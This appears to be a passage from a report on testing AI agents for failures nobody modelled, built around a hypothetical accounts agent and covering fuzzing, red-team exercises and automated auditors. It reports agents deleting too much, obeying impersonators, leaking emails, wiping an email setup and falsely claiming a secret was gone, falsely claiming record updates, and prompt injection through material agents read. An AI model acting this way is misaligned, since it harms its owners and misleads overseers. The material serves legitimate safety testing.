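Park (2017), in *Data-Based Semi-Automatic Hazard Identification for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios*, sorts 21 chemical accidents from Kaszniak's review by what went wrong with the hazard analysis. In nine cases, nobody had done an analysis. In eight, the analysts had neglected the lessons of past experience, and in the other four they had no credible scenario for the accident. On these figures, doing the analysis and reading about earlier accidents would have addressed the stated failing in 17 of the 21 cases.

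This kind of diligence will probably help less with agents than with chemical plants. Plants mostly contain familiar equipment with decades of accident reports, but a model that gained an ability last month has no such history.

Still, the analysts in earlier studies could have found many of the failures they missed. The hospital teams could have looked up the omitted doses in their own incident reports, and the pharmacists could have asked a nurse about needles. More time, a better checklist, a second team or a language model would make all of these failures easier to find. A firm that has tried none of those measures can't blame what it missed on the limits of analysis.

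The forwarding rule, the loan and the refunds are different, because effort would be better spent examining or running the system than extending the list. The firm could find the forwarding rule with an hour in the mailbox settings, but not with another week on the guide words. It would probably have to run the new model with an empty account to learn that it arranges loans. The refunds would show up in the agent's sent mail long before anyone thought of adding customers to the diagram.

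## Fuzzing and random testing

A fuzzer varies inputs automatically, so it might try the new model with an empty account even if nobody at the joinery firm had thought of that case. Over the years, security engineers have found many faults in ordinary software by fuzzing it.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Take a program that reads image files. A coverage-guided fuzzer needs the program and usually a few sample images to start from, known as seeds. It then works as follows:

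1. Before testing begins, a special compiler adds code that records which branches the program takes. A branch is one outcome of a decision, such as whether an image is in colour.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed and changes it at random, for instance by altering a few bytes.
3. It runs the program on the changed file.
4. If the program takes a branch that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer adds the changed file to its seeds. Otherwise it usually discards the file.
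5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file for a programmer to examine.
6. It goes back to step 2, often more than a thousand times a second.

Step 4 makes the search much faster. Suppose a program reaches a fault only if a file begins with the letters PAID. Random four-byte openings would match about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program checks one letter at a time, a file that begins with P takes a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and builds on it. Each letter then takes about 256 tries, and the whole word about 1,000, if the fuzzer is changing the right byte.

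Fuzzing doesn't require anyone to imagine a scenario or know what the program is for. An image viewer and a payroll system should both run without crashing, so a crash works as a test oracle for either. Some memory errors don't crash a program, so testers add a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which forces a crash when one occurs. Google has run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016. *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that by 2020 they had found about 16,000 bugs in Google's Chrome browser and 11,000 in other open-source projects.

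A program can carry out a harmful action without crashing. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wanted a restricted account on a computer. The agent changed the login settings for the whole machine, which made it easier to break into, but every command ran normally. The joinery firm's payments on the Monday before payday also go through normally. A fuzzer that looked only for crashes would pass both the commands and the payments.

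### Random tests and chosen categories

Software engineers have long argued about whether to sample inputs at random or choose them by category. In partition testing, a tester divides all inputs into classes and runs at least one test from each. In random testing, she draws tests from the whole range of inputs and ignores the classes. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) cites a 1978 book that recommended random testing for the final test of a program and a 1979 book that called it probably the poorest testing method.

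Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An evaluation of random testing*, used simulation to compare random testing with partition testing, which divides the inputs into classes and tests each class. They ran one test in each of 25 or 50 classes. About one class in fifty failed on nearly every input, and the rest failed on fewer than 5%. Partition testing found failures only slightly more often than the same number of random tests. Since random testing saves the work of devising classes, they suggested that it may often be more cost-effective.

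That result surprised many people, including Hamlet and Taylor. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), they varied the simulation's settings, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. In one of the original cases, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests chosen by class.

But the simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than released software should. Hamlet and Taylor therefore also simulated programs with a low overall failure rate and 24 "hidden" classes, which random inputs seldom reached. Partition testing was clearly better if each hidden class had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, but random testing was clearly better if the chance was only 0.1%. They concluded that categories help when the tester already has some idea where the failures are.

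Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed mathematically, in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, that a partition works well if failing inputs make up a large share of one class, and that a bad partition can be many times worse than none. Suppose nine of ten classes are tiny and harmless, and the tenth contains nearly all inputs, including the ones that fail. With one test per class, only one test could find a failure, whereas nearly all of ten random tests could. Giving larger classes proportionally more tests avoids this problem. Chen and Yu later proved that, under certain conditions, this approach is at least as good as random testing wherever the failures are. Gutjahr (1999) found that earlier comparisons had favoured random testing by treating the failure rates as known.

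The classes of a partition cover every possible input, so even a failure that nobody imagined belongs to some class and has a chance of turning up. A suite derived from a threat model, like the joinery firm's seven items, lacks that coverage. To turn the items into a partition, the firm would have to add an eighth class, "all other situations", and draw tests from it at random.

### A failure on one input in a thousand

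Suppose one in every thousand documents the firm receives is a credit note, meaning the supplier owes the firm money. The agent mistakes every credit note for an invoice and pays it.

If the firm runs the agent on 1,000 documents drawn at random from its real post, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 3,000 documents, it is 95%. A single test is enough to find the failure if "credit notes" is a category on the firm's list, but if credit notes fall outside every category the firm tests, repeating those tests will never find the failure.

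Which method is better depends on the number of tests and the quality of the list. With 100 tests, random sampling finds the failure 9.5% of the time. A list of 100 categories with one test each does better if there is more than a 9.5% chance that credit notes are on it. The hospital teams' lists covered roughly 60% of the events that staff reported, and a list that good would do much better than random sampling. With 1,000 tests, such a list and random sampling are about equal, because running the same 100 categories ten times adds nothing. The firm would do best to combine the methods. With 100 tests from the list and 900 on random documents, it would find the failure about 84% of the time.

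These figures apply to a fairly common failure. If only one document in a million caused a failure, 1,000 random tests would have a 0.1% chance of including one, and even a poor list would be the better choice. The firm also needs an oracle that recognises a paid credit note as a mistake. Hamlet and Taylor considered large-scale random testing impractical without some mechanical way to judge the results.

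Another advantage of random tests is that they can support a prediction about real use. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that about 4.6 million clean runs give 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses. One clean test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that it fails less than about once in 25. The prediction holds only if the tests follow the operational profile, the mix of situations that the program meets in practice. Chen and colleagues note that developers of a new product often don't know this mix, and that it changes over time and from user to user. A fuzzer's altered files don't follow the operational profile, so the share that cause a crash is a poor guide to how often customers will see one.

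### Estimating the chance of something new

A fuzzer that has found nothing new for an hour may have finished, or may be a minute away from a discovery. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method from ecologists, who face the same question when they count species in a forest. The Good-Turing estimate uses the species they have seen exactly once:

chance that the next run shows a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / *n*

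Here *n* is the number of runs so far. Suppose the joinery firm runs the agent on 2,000 random documents and sees nine kinds of failure, five of them repeatedly and four only once. The estimate is 4/2,000, or 0.2%, so the firm should expect a new kind about once in every 500 further runs.

To see why this works, imagine that any one of the 2,000 runs had come last. It would have shown something new only if its failure appeared in none of the other 1,999. That is true of exactly four runs, so if the next run is like the ones before it, its chance of showing something new should be about four in 2,000.

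The estimate doesn't help if the firm has seen no failures, because zero divided by *n* is zero even after only ten runs. Böhme avoids this problem by counting each different path through the program as a kind. A first crash would also count as a new kind, so the chance of finding a new kind is an upper limit on the chance of finding a crash.

In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had exercised 447 paths exactly once, which gives a chance of about one in 142,000 that the next input would reveal a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, AFL had found no crashes, only 95 such paths remained, and the chance of revealing a new path had dropped to one in 1.3 million.

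A related formula, which also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice, estimates how many paths exist in total. Its estimates were less steady, falling from about 6,370 paths after 12 hours to about 5,200 after 24. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the second estimate was too low and the first was probably much too high.

Good-Turing estimation assumes that runs are independent draws from a fixed mix of inputs, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes the mix whenever it saves a new seed. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) show in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during the search, so an early estimate can understate the remaining risk.

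The estimate can also be far too high when one run reveals many new things. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program whose hundredth run enters a long stretch of code for the first time. The number of parts seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated chance of something new becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one part seen only once. Only three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this version's median error was a fifth of the original's.

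Even a perfect estimate would apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate and failures the oracle can detect. It also would not show whether the firm's next new kind of failure would be as minor as a misspelt supplier's name or as serious as an empty bank account.

### The cost of the next discovery

Each new discovery tends to require more computing power than the last. Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to rediscover the same faults. For example, 512 machines would need less than a minute to crash as many programs as one machine crashed in almost six hours. But finding one more fault in the same time might require twice as many machines, and the next might require doubling them again.

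A fuzzer finds common failures first. Suppose an agent has five kinds of failure, which affect one run in 100, one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and so on. A thousand runs will almost certainly reveal the first kind and probably the second. Each further kind takes about ten times as many runs to find as the one before.

Böhme and Falk estimated the results for thousands of machines by dividing the times from real searches, assuming that machines work together without any loss. Real searches would take more machine time. Their evidence on security flaws is also narrower than their evidence on code coverage, because it comes from 25 programs with one known flaw each. The pattern applies to a single fuzzer with a fixed method, so a tester who has stopped finding anything could get further by changing the starting files or the oracle than by renting more machines.

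Testers of agents will run into this problem sooner. AFL tried 124.8 million inputs in a day. An agent that took a minute per task would need about 237 years to get through as many, or nearly three months with 1,000 copies running in parallel. An agent fuzzer therefore has to choose its inputs much more carefully.

### What to vary in an agent's work

A fuzzer for agents can vary the user's request, the results that tools return and the state of the simulated world.

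| What changes | Original | Variation | A failure it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "Pay the invoices due this week" | "Clear the invoice backlog before I'm back" | The agent pays invoices that the firm disputes |
| Tool output | The bank confirms a payment | The bank reports the payment as pending | The agent pays again |
| Environment state | One Marsh Timber on the supplier list | Two companies with that name | The agent pays the wrong one |

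Random changes to single letters would mostly produce typos, so researchers usually have a language model write the variations. Branch coverage is also a less useful guide, because the software around the model may run the same few lines whether the agent pays an honest supplier or a thief. The difference lies in the model's decisions. A fuzzer could instead save inputs that lead to a new sequence of tool calls. But if nearly every run produced a different sequence, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows something new would stay close to 100%.

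### Oracles for orderly harm

Since an agent can do harm without crashing, the fuzzer needs other rules that apply to every run. The joinery firm might use these:

- The agent makes no payment over £2,000 without the owner's approval.
- It changes no file outside the folder for the task.
- It emails nobody who isn't in the address book or the current conversation.
- No payment that the bank has scheduled for the following week fails.

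Each rule reflects somebody's idea of harm, but it also covers ways of causing that harm that nobody has thought of. The third rule, for example, would catch the loan.

Rules about permission are easier to apply consistently than rules about harm. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes 128 scenarios, each listing the actions the agent may take and the resources it may use, such as files and accounts. When a Claude model judged every scenario twice, its answers agreed on authorisation in all 128, but on whether an action was harmful in only 104. The model could have made the same mistake twice, though a human reviewer later confirmed all 40 of the cases they checked, including the 24 disputed ones. Permitted actions can still do harm, as did the nine payments that emptied the firm's account.

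An oracle may also need facts that don't appear in the agent's conversation. If the owner cancelled an order by telephone, the agent's payment for it looks correct to anyone who reads only the emails. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compares checks on visible content with checks against the state of the world. In its risky cases, human reviewers found that agents broke a policy in 286 of 300 runs. Adding the policy to the agents' instructions reduced this to 122, still too many for a firm to rely on instructions alone.

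Language models can help write general rules, but someone has to review what they write. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which many model-written rules were false or trivial, such as a rule that a function returns the right type of value. Newer models may do better. A false rule soon becomes obvious because it raises alarms on correct runs, but a trivial one passes everything and can make a test look more thorough than it is.

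Another option is to have a model judge each run. The model can flag behavior that no rule mentions, so it is the closest equivalent to a crash detector for harm that occurs without a crash. It also makes mistakes, and Jones and colleagues measured how many.

### What agent fuzzers have found

Jones and colleagues built a fuzzer called AutoElicit for agents that operate a computer as a person would. They began with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for such agents. A language model proposed a harm that could occur during each task and reworded the request to make that harm more likely, while other models checked that the new request was still realistic and innocent. The agent then attempted the task, and a judge looked for harm. If the judge found none, the fuzzer used its comments to revise the request, up to ten times.

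To make sure the harm came from the rewording, the researchers ran each original task five times and, for their main results, kept only tasks in which the agent did no harm. With Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku as the agent, up to 73% of the starting variations for operating-system tasks eventually led to harm, as did up to 61% of those for multi-application tasks. The judge rated the harm as high or critical for about one variation in ten. Vague requests to clean up, for instance, led agents to delete too much. Most of the variations that led to harm had to be revised at least once first, so a tester who wrote one variation of each task and never revised it would have missed them.

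The true rates are probably lower. Human reviewers confirmed about 80% of the runs they checked that the judge had labelled harmful, and if that share held for the rest, the 73% would drop to about 58%. The judge seemed better at recognising harmless runs, with 49 correct out of 50, although with so small a sample its error rate could be as high as about 11%. False alarms are more tolerable than misses in a fuzzer, because a person can review the flagged runs, but nobody reviews the harmful runs that the judge passes.

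The failures also occurred in other models. Jones and colleagues took 117 rewordings that people had confirmed as successful and tried each three times on seven other agents. Between 35% and 54% of the rewordings caused harm at least once, depending on the agent.

Other fuzzers target security and business rules. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) reports 365 different vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular agents, of which 83% appeared only when the agent used several tools in sequence. HAZOP and STRIDE can miss such combinations. The search used only about 330,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per vulnerability. *AgenTest* (2026) describes a program that extracts business rules from an agent's documentation and from general knowledge of the field, then builds a situation and a conversation to test each one. Two models broke 89 and 121 different rules respectively, including rules about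 authorisation and asking the customer to confirm.

These results show that automated variation finds many failures that a fixed set of tasks doesn't reveal. It is less clear how many of them were unmodelled. A competent tester with "the agent deletes files it should keep" on her list might well have written a vague clean-up request herself. AutoElicit also relied on a list, using templates of common harms to guide the model that proposed what might go wrong. Jones and colleagues compared their fuzzer with other automated methods, but not with tests written from a threat model. A fairer comparison would give fuzzing and threat-model tests the same budget and agent, then count the serious failures that only one of them found.

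*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) gives a method for part of that count. It classifies every existing test by the type of fault, the point in the agent's work where the fault occurs and the kind of situation, then accepts a generated test as new only if no existing test matches it. But the first two classifications use fixed lists of labels, so a failure of an unfamiliar type would have to go under an existing label.

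The joinery firm could find its payday problem with a fuzzer that varied the date and the account balance and let each run continue into the next week. The rule about failed bank payments would catch the problem only if the simulated bank included wage payments. A simulation copied from the firm's real records would include them, but one built to test the seven items probably wouldn't. The fuzzer could expose the forwarding rule only if the firm had copied the mailbox's settings along with its emails.

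## Open-ended red teaming

Suppose the joinery firm pays an outsider to spend a day trying to make the invoice agent misbehave. If the firm asks her to get a false invoice paid by any trick she likes, she chooses only the method. If it gives her a copy of the mailbox and asks what could go wrong, she also chooses which harm to look for and what counts as a failure.

Red teaming is open-ended to the extent that the testers make all three of these choices. Testers who are free to choose their methods mostly find new routes to harms already on the list. Those routes matter because an attacker needs only one that works. But testers can add a missing harm to the list only if they are also free to notice and report harms that nobody asked about.

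Exercises called red teaming differ widely in how much freedom they give testers. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested seven AI applications with preset prompts, red teamers and ordinary users. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a public competition to attack agents. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's in-house red team reviews its own work. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes one of the freest exercises, in which twenty researchers could try whatever they liked on a group of agents for two weeks in February 2026. Petri, a program from Anthropic, has one AI model test another.

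| Exercise | Who chooses the harm | Who chooses the method | Who decides whether a run failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, preset prompts | NIST | NIST | Annotators, using preset rules |
| ARIA, red teaming | NIST | Participants | Annotators, using preset rules |
| Public competition | Organisers | Participants | AI judges, using preset criteria, with human appeals |
| Petri | Whoever writes the instructions | An AI model | Another AI model, using preset scales |
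| Microsoft's red team | The team, for each product | The team | The team, with specialists where needed |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Participants | Participants | Participants |

### Exploratory testing of ordinary software

Controlled comparisons of free exploration with written tests come from ordinary software. In *Defect Detection Efficiency*, Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2007) had 79 software engineering students test a text editor that contained real and planted faults. Each student spent one 90-minute session following test cases written beforehand and another exploring different features without any. Students found an average of 7.0 defects by exploring and 6.4 with test cases, a difference that could easily be chance. The defects found by the two methods were also similar in type, severity and difficulty. Students made more false reports when they used test cases, and the 90 minutes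 did not include writing the test cases.

*Are test cases needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2014) had much the same result with 51 students. In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2015) studied 24 professionals and 46 students. Those who explored found about eight defects each, and those who used test cases found about two. But the second group had to write its test cases within the 90 minutes allowed, so it had much less time for testing.

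On this evidence, a tester with an hour and a half to spare should probably explore. The evidence is weaker that exploration finds faults test writers could not have imagined, because both approaches found the same sorts of fault in the 2007 experiment. Written tests also stay useful after the session, since the joinery firm can rerun them when it changes the model.

*One Technique is Not Enough* (Austin and Williams, 2011) compared four ways of finding security flaws in two electronic health record systems: exploratory manual attacks, systematic manual attacks, automated attack tools and automated source-code analysis. Systematic attacks found the most design flaws, source-code analysis found the most coding errors, and automated attack tools found the most flaws per hour. Exploratory attacks led on none of these measures, and Austin and Williams did not include them in their advice to teams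 with little time.

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on another medical records system, and exploration did better this time. Source-code analysis again found the most flaws, but exploratory attacks found more severe ones.

Austin and Williams found almost no individual flaw with more than one technique, and in the later study each technique found flaws that the others missed. This small overlap is a good reason to add exploration to a derived suite rather than replace the suite with it. It does not give a reliable estimate of how many flaws remain, because the techniques look for different things.

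### New routes and new kinds of failure

The competition ran for about a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break rules in 44 simulated workplaces, and they succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attackers succeeded in 27% of sessions when they hid instructions in material the agent read while working, compared with 6% when they addressed the agent directly. Participants made every model fail on every type of behaviour the organisers had chosen.

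The organisers had written a goal and success criteria for each scenario, so all 62,000 successes were instances of harms they had already thought of. The competition added information about how attacks succeed and how often. Successful attacks fell into recognisable strategies, and many that worked on one model also worked on others. The joinery firm already has hidden instructions on its list, so it would learn from the competition that this item needs far more than one test, but not that the list was missing any items.

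ARIA's applications were chatbots that planned meals, planned trips or discussed television series without giving away the plot. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. A plot twist, for example, represented private or dangerous information. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled as red teamers and tried to produce as many violations as possible. Field testers instead used a chatbot until they had what they needed.

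NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application | Preset prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each kind of testing gave the highest score for one application. The meal planner did worst on eight fixed prompts, which covered topics such as a nut allergy and coeliac disease, so a short, well-chosen list can reveal more than many attackers do. The comparison is rough because the scores combine different questions. The field testing score, for instance, includes users' own opinions of the chatbot.

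NIST also asked the red teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside the original scenario. Their answers would be directly relevant to unmodelled failures, but ARIA's example scores don't use them. Those scores measure how often applications broke rules that NIST had written in advance.

Bullwinkel and colleagues make the bolder claim that red teaming, as practised at Microsoft, can discover new categories of harm, whereas safety benchmarks measure familiar ones. In their example, the team asked how a criminal would use a model that might be unusually persuasive, then connected it to speech software and built a system that could conduct a scam by voice. The result was useful, but the team had thought of the scam before testing, so the new category came from threat modelling and the test confirmed it. This matches the team's advice to start with possible impacts and work backwards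 to how an attacker could cause them.

In another case, the team examined an AI application that processed video and found an outdated component with a flaw that might let an attacker reach internal systems. The flaw was of a well-known type, but anyone who tested only the AI model would have missed it. Microsoft had carried out more than 80 such operations by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases and do not say how many findings were new and how many were familiar, so their claim about new categories rests on examples.

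*Agents of Chaos* has better examples. Six agents ran continuously on separate machines, with email, a shared chat server and almost unlimited control over their own files. The researchers wrote up eleven cases of harmful behaviour. Some would be on most threat lists, such as agents passing private emails to strangers and obeying someone posing as their owner. The joinery firm's items about wages and false suppliers cover similar failures.

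Other cases are much harder to imagine in advance. One researcher gave an agent a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret, to see whether it would tell its owner. The agent revealed that a secret existed but not what it was. She then asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. After she approved this twice, it wiped its own email setup, which the owner had to reinstall. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

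A scenario test for this worry would have checked whether the owner learned the password, and the agent would have passed. The researchers caught the failure because the owner lost something he needed and was there to complain.

In another session, a researcher was trying to draw two agents into an endless conversation. One of them mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly so the two could compare. Shapira and colleagues note that no common evaluations exist for situations like this, which arise only when several agents share a channel.

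In both cases, someone was investigating one concern and found a different failure. The competition had no way to reward such a finding. Still, Shapira and colleagues had given their agents more freedom than the makers of the underlying software recommend, including access for people the owners had no reason to trust. Their study shows that these failures can happen, but not how many of them would also occur in a carefully configured office agent.

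### The threat model nobody wrote down

Participants in open-ended red teaming still have to choose where to look. Most of the cases in *Agents of Chaos* began with an objective, such as finding out whether an agent protects sensitive information, which is in effect an entry in a threat model. The participants were all AI researchers, and the organisers encouraged them to break the agents. The study also set aside familiar weaknesses of language models unless they affected the safety or security of real users.

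Shapira and colleagues were looking for security breaches, and this focus led them to leave an ordinary failure out of their eleven cases, which was reasonable for their purposes. During setup, the owners asked the agents to check their email and reply when appropriate, and the agents answered the same messages repeatedly. The owners eventually restricted them to unread mail. The researchers mention the repeated replies as a difficulty of configuration, but in an accounts office the same error could mean paying an invoice twice.

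Who is recruited affects what a red team looks for, even before it receives instructions. Kennedy and colleagues repeat the common criticism that in-house red teams may know too much about the product, prefer the developer's own categories of harm and come from too few backgrounds. ARIA therefore admitted any adult living in the United States and specifically invited lawyers and ethicists as well as engineers. A later exercise in Singapore covered nine countries and languages to find biases that depend on culture.

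But recruiting widely doesn't help much if the rules then narrow the search. ARIA's participants had three scenarios and a set of guardrails to break. For a follow-up at a security conference in October 2024, the organisers chose red teamers from the 30 highest scorers and gave them six categories of risk. High scorers had shown that they could break preset rules, which is a different skill from noticing that a rule is missing. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the exercise uncovered 139 new ways to break AI systems, though the organisers had not published the results. Those 139 could all fall within the six categories. Participants also had to assess how useful the categories were, which gave them a chance to object to the list.

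Prizes can have the same effect. The 2025 competition divided $171,800 among participants according to how many successful attacks they made, how quickly they made them and who broke a model first. If the joinery firm paid its outsider £50 for each false payment, she would have reason to find one trick and reuse it all day, since an afternoon spent on cash flow might earn her nothing. The search would be more useful if the firm paid only for the first example of each kind of failure, including kinds not among its seven items.

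Writing down the hidden threat model would also help. Each tester could note what she looked for, even when she found nothing. If five security consultants spent the day impersonating suppliers, the firm could see from their notes that nobody had examined ordinary invoices, and give the bookkeeper the next turn.

### How automated auditors work

People are expensive, and they tire. Petri hands the searching to AI models, in a process that Anthropic describes roughly as follows:

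1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test.
2. An auditor model turns it into a scenario. It writes the target model's background instructions, invents tools for it to use and plays the user.
3. The target responds. When it calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so the target may read emails and move money that don't exist.
4. If the conversation is leading nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
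5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on several scales.
6. People read the most interesting transcripts and revise the scenarios.

For the joinery firm, a seed might read, "Find out whether an accounts agent will pay a supplier whose bank details have changed in suspicious circumstances." The auditor would invent the supplier, the mailbox and the bank. Over many turns, it could flatter the agent, hurry it or pretend to be the owner. This searches more widely than mutating a fixed request, because the auditor can respond to whatever the agent does.

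The argument for automation is that it covers more behaviours. *Petri*, which announced the release of the tool of that name in October 2025, warns that developers who can test only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. The first release came with 111 seeds, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

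Each seed, however, is an item of a threat model. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains that the seed specifies the type of audit and the auditor builds its scenario to match. An auditor with 181 seeds can explore 181 concerns in many ways. If no seed concerns an agent that makes correct payments at the wrong time, the auditor may never test for that failure. The firm could write a vaguer seed, such as "find out how this agent could harm the business", but the auditor would then have to supply the threat model from its own knowledge.

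*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the instructions matter. The study used Petri to test coding agents on impossible programming tasks, with four combinations of auditor and target. Judges scored the extent of the targets' improper workarounds from 1 to 10. In some runs, the auditor also received records of the target's performance on a related benchmark and the abstract of the paper that introduced that benchmark. With this material, scores rose for all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

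Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues removed the records of the target's past behaviour and left the auditor only the abstract, a paragraph about what other researchers had looked for. This suggests that the increase did not come mainly from the auditor learning the target's weaknesses from those records. The effect disappeared when they framed the same behaviour differently, and neither of the other two behaviours they studied showed a consistent effect.

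Other researchers give the auditor a real codebase to draw on to make tests more realistic, but doing so here lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Slater and colleagues had suggested beforehand that a codebase might tie the auditor to one setting and limit its creativity. The exact figures are uncertain, with 20 runs for each combination and condition. But a developer can't tell from a low score alone whether the target behaves well or the auditor searched badly.

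The auditor's own safeguards can also narrow the search, a restriction a real attacker would not have. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor in tests of whether agents follow harmful instructions, automatic checks flagged its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused them. Slater and colleagues had to leave those combinations out of their analysis of that behaviour.

Petri's judge can partly make up for the limits of the seeds, because it can score things that the seed didn't mention. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests ways of investigating models with hidden behaviours, uses one scale for concerning behaviour and another for "unprompted bizarre behavior". It runs 106 seeds three times each and forwards the 50 transcripts with the highest combined scores. A judge like this might well flag an agent that deleted a genuine supplier during a test about fraud. It would be less likely to flag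 nine punctual payments, because nothing about them is bizarre. Judges also disagree with one another. The three that Slater and colleagues used agreed only moderately on the behaviours they scored.

A deeper limitation is that the auditor invents the world in which the target acts. As with a fuzzer's simulated bank, anything specific to the joinery firm is missing unless somebody supplies it, here through the seed or its accompanying materials.

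### Repeatability, rates and scope

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the practice and found significant questions about what the term meant. It considered red teaming valuable, but warned that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company can truthfully announce that experts attacked its product for a month without saying what they looked for.

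Critics often complain that red teaming is hard to repeat. If one tester breaks the agent in March and another finds no failures in September, the agent may have improved or the second tester may have been less skilled. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, attribute part of the problem to a lack of formal procedures and mature tools. They recommend borrowing both from cybersecurity, where red teams agree on rules of engagement in advance and imitate particular kinds of attacker.

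Another remedy is to turn each discovery into a permanent test. The organisers of the 2025 competition selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes that experts write traps, scoring guidelines and audit rules once, so that software can apply them to every new version of an agent. Bousetouane works for the company behind the software, but one of the software's checks, which compares what an agent says it did with the log of its tool calls, is easy to verify. In 23,500 turns of testing, this check caught agents that claimed to have updated a record without doing so.

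These methods make the findings repeatable, but not the search that produced them. Once the firm has a permanent test for the payday problem, the problem becomes the eighth item on its list. To learn whether the search is reliable, the firm would have to give two teams the same brief and compare what they find.

Critics also object that a count of discoveries can't be converted into a failure rate without the number of attempts. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt. They argue that one concrete example is enough to prove a vulnerability, whereas demonstrating robustness takes extensive evidence. They are right that one example can show that a problem exists, but it doesn't help a firm decide which of eleven problems to fix first.

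The competition did record its attempts, and about 3.4% of them succeeded. The overall success rate was 12.7% when the organisers counted by session, because a participant could try many times in one session. Neither rate predicts how often the joinery firm's agent will fail in ordinary use, when almost nobody is attacking it.

If the red teamers worked separately, the firm could use capture-recapture to estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered, which would be a more useful number. The estimate will probably be too low if both testers are security consultants, as it is for two similar hazard teams.

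*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) makes the criticism most relevant to unmodelled failures. It argues that testers concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect what happens between models, users and their surroundings. A review that Sinha and colleagues draw on supports this. It covered 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. All the AI teams attacked an AI component, but none reported exploiting the conventional software around it. None of the cybersecurity teams attacked an AI component. An agent that pays invoices contains both AI and conventional software, so a thief will attack whichever is weaker.

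Red teaming may be better in practice than the papers suggest. Microsoft's team recommends attacking whole systems and found its video flaw that way, and most of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* would be impossible in a model without email, memory or files. But testing the whole technical system still leaves out the office that uses it. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to start before anything is built. Lawyers, managers and specialists in the field would ask whether the project needs AI and how it could work against the people it is meant to serve. This would amount to a hazard analysis, and the joinery firm would still need to include the bookkeeper in it.

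## Incident reports and replayed real use

Records of real use can include failures that nobody modelled, because customers, banks and the calendar create the situations the agent faces. The joinery firm's threat model omits unpaid wages, but if the firm uses its agent through enough paydays, its records will sooner or later include them.

Somebody or something still has to notice the failure. The firm will learn about the unpaid wages on Tuesday, when its staff complain. It may never learn that the bank's statements are going to a retired accountant, who may be deleting them unread. Both failures are in the firm's logs, but only the wage failure has an oracle, meaning a way to tell that something went wrong. In real use, even a quick oracle responds after the harm, whereas a failure in a simulated mailbox doesn't affect anyone's wages.

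### From an event to a published report

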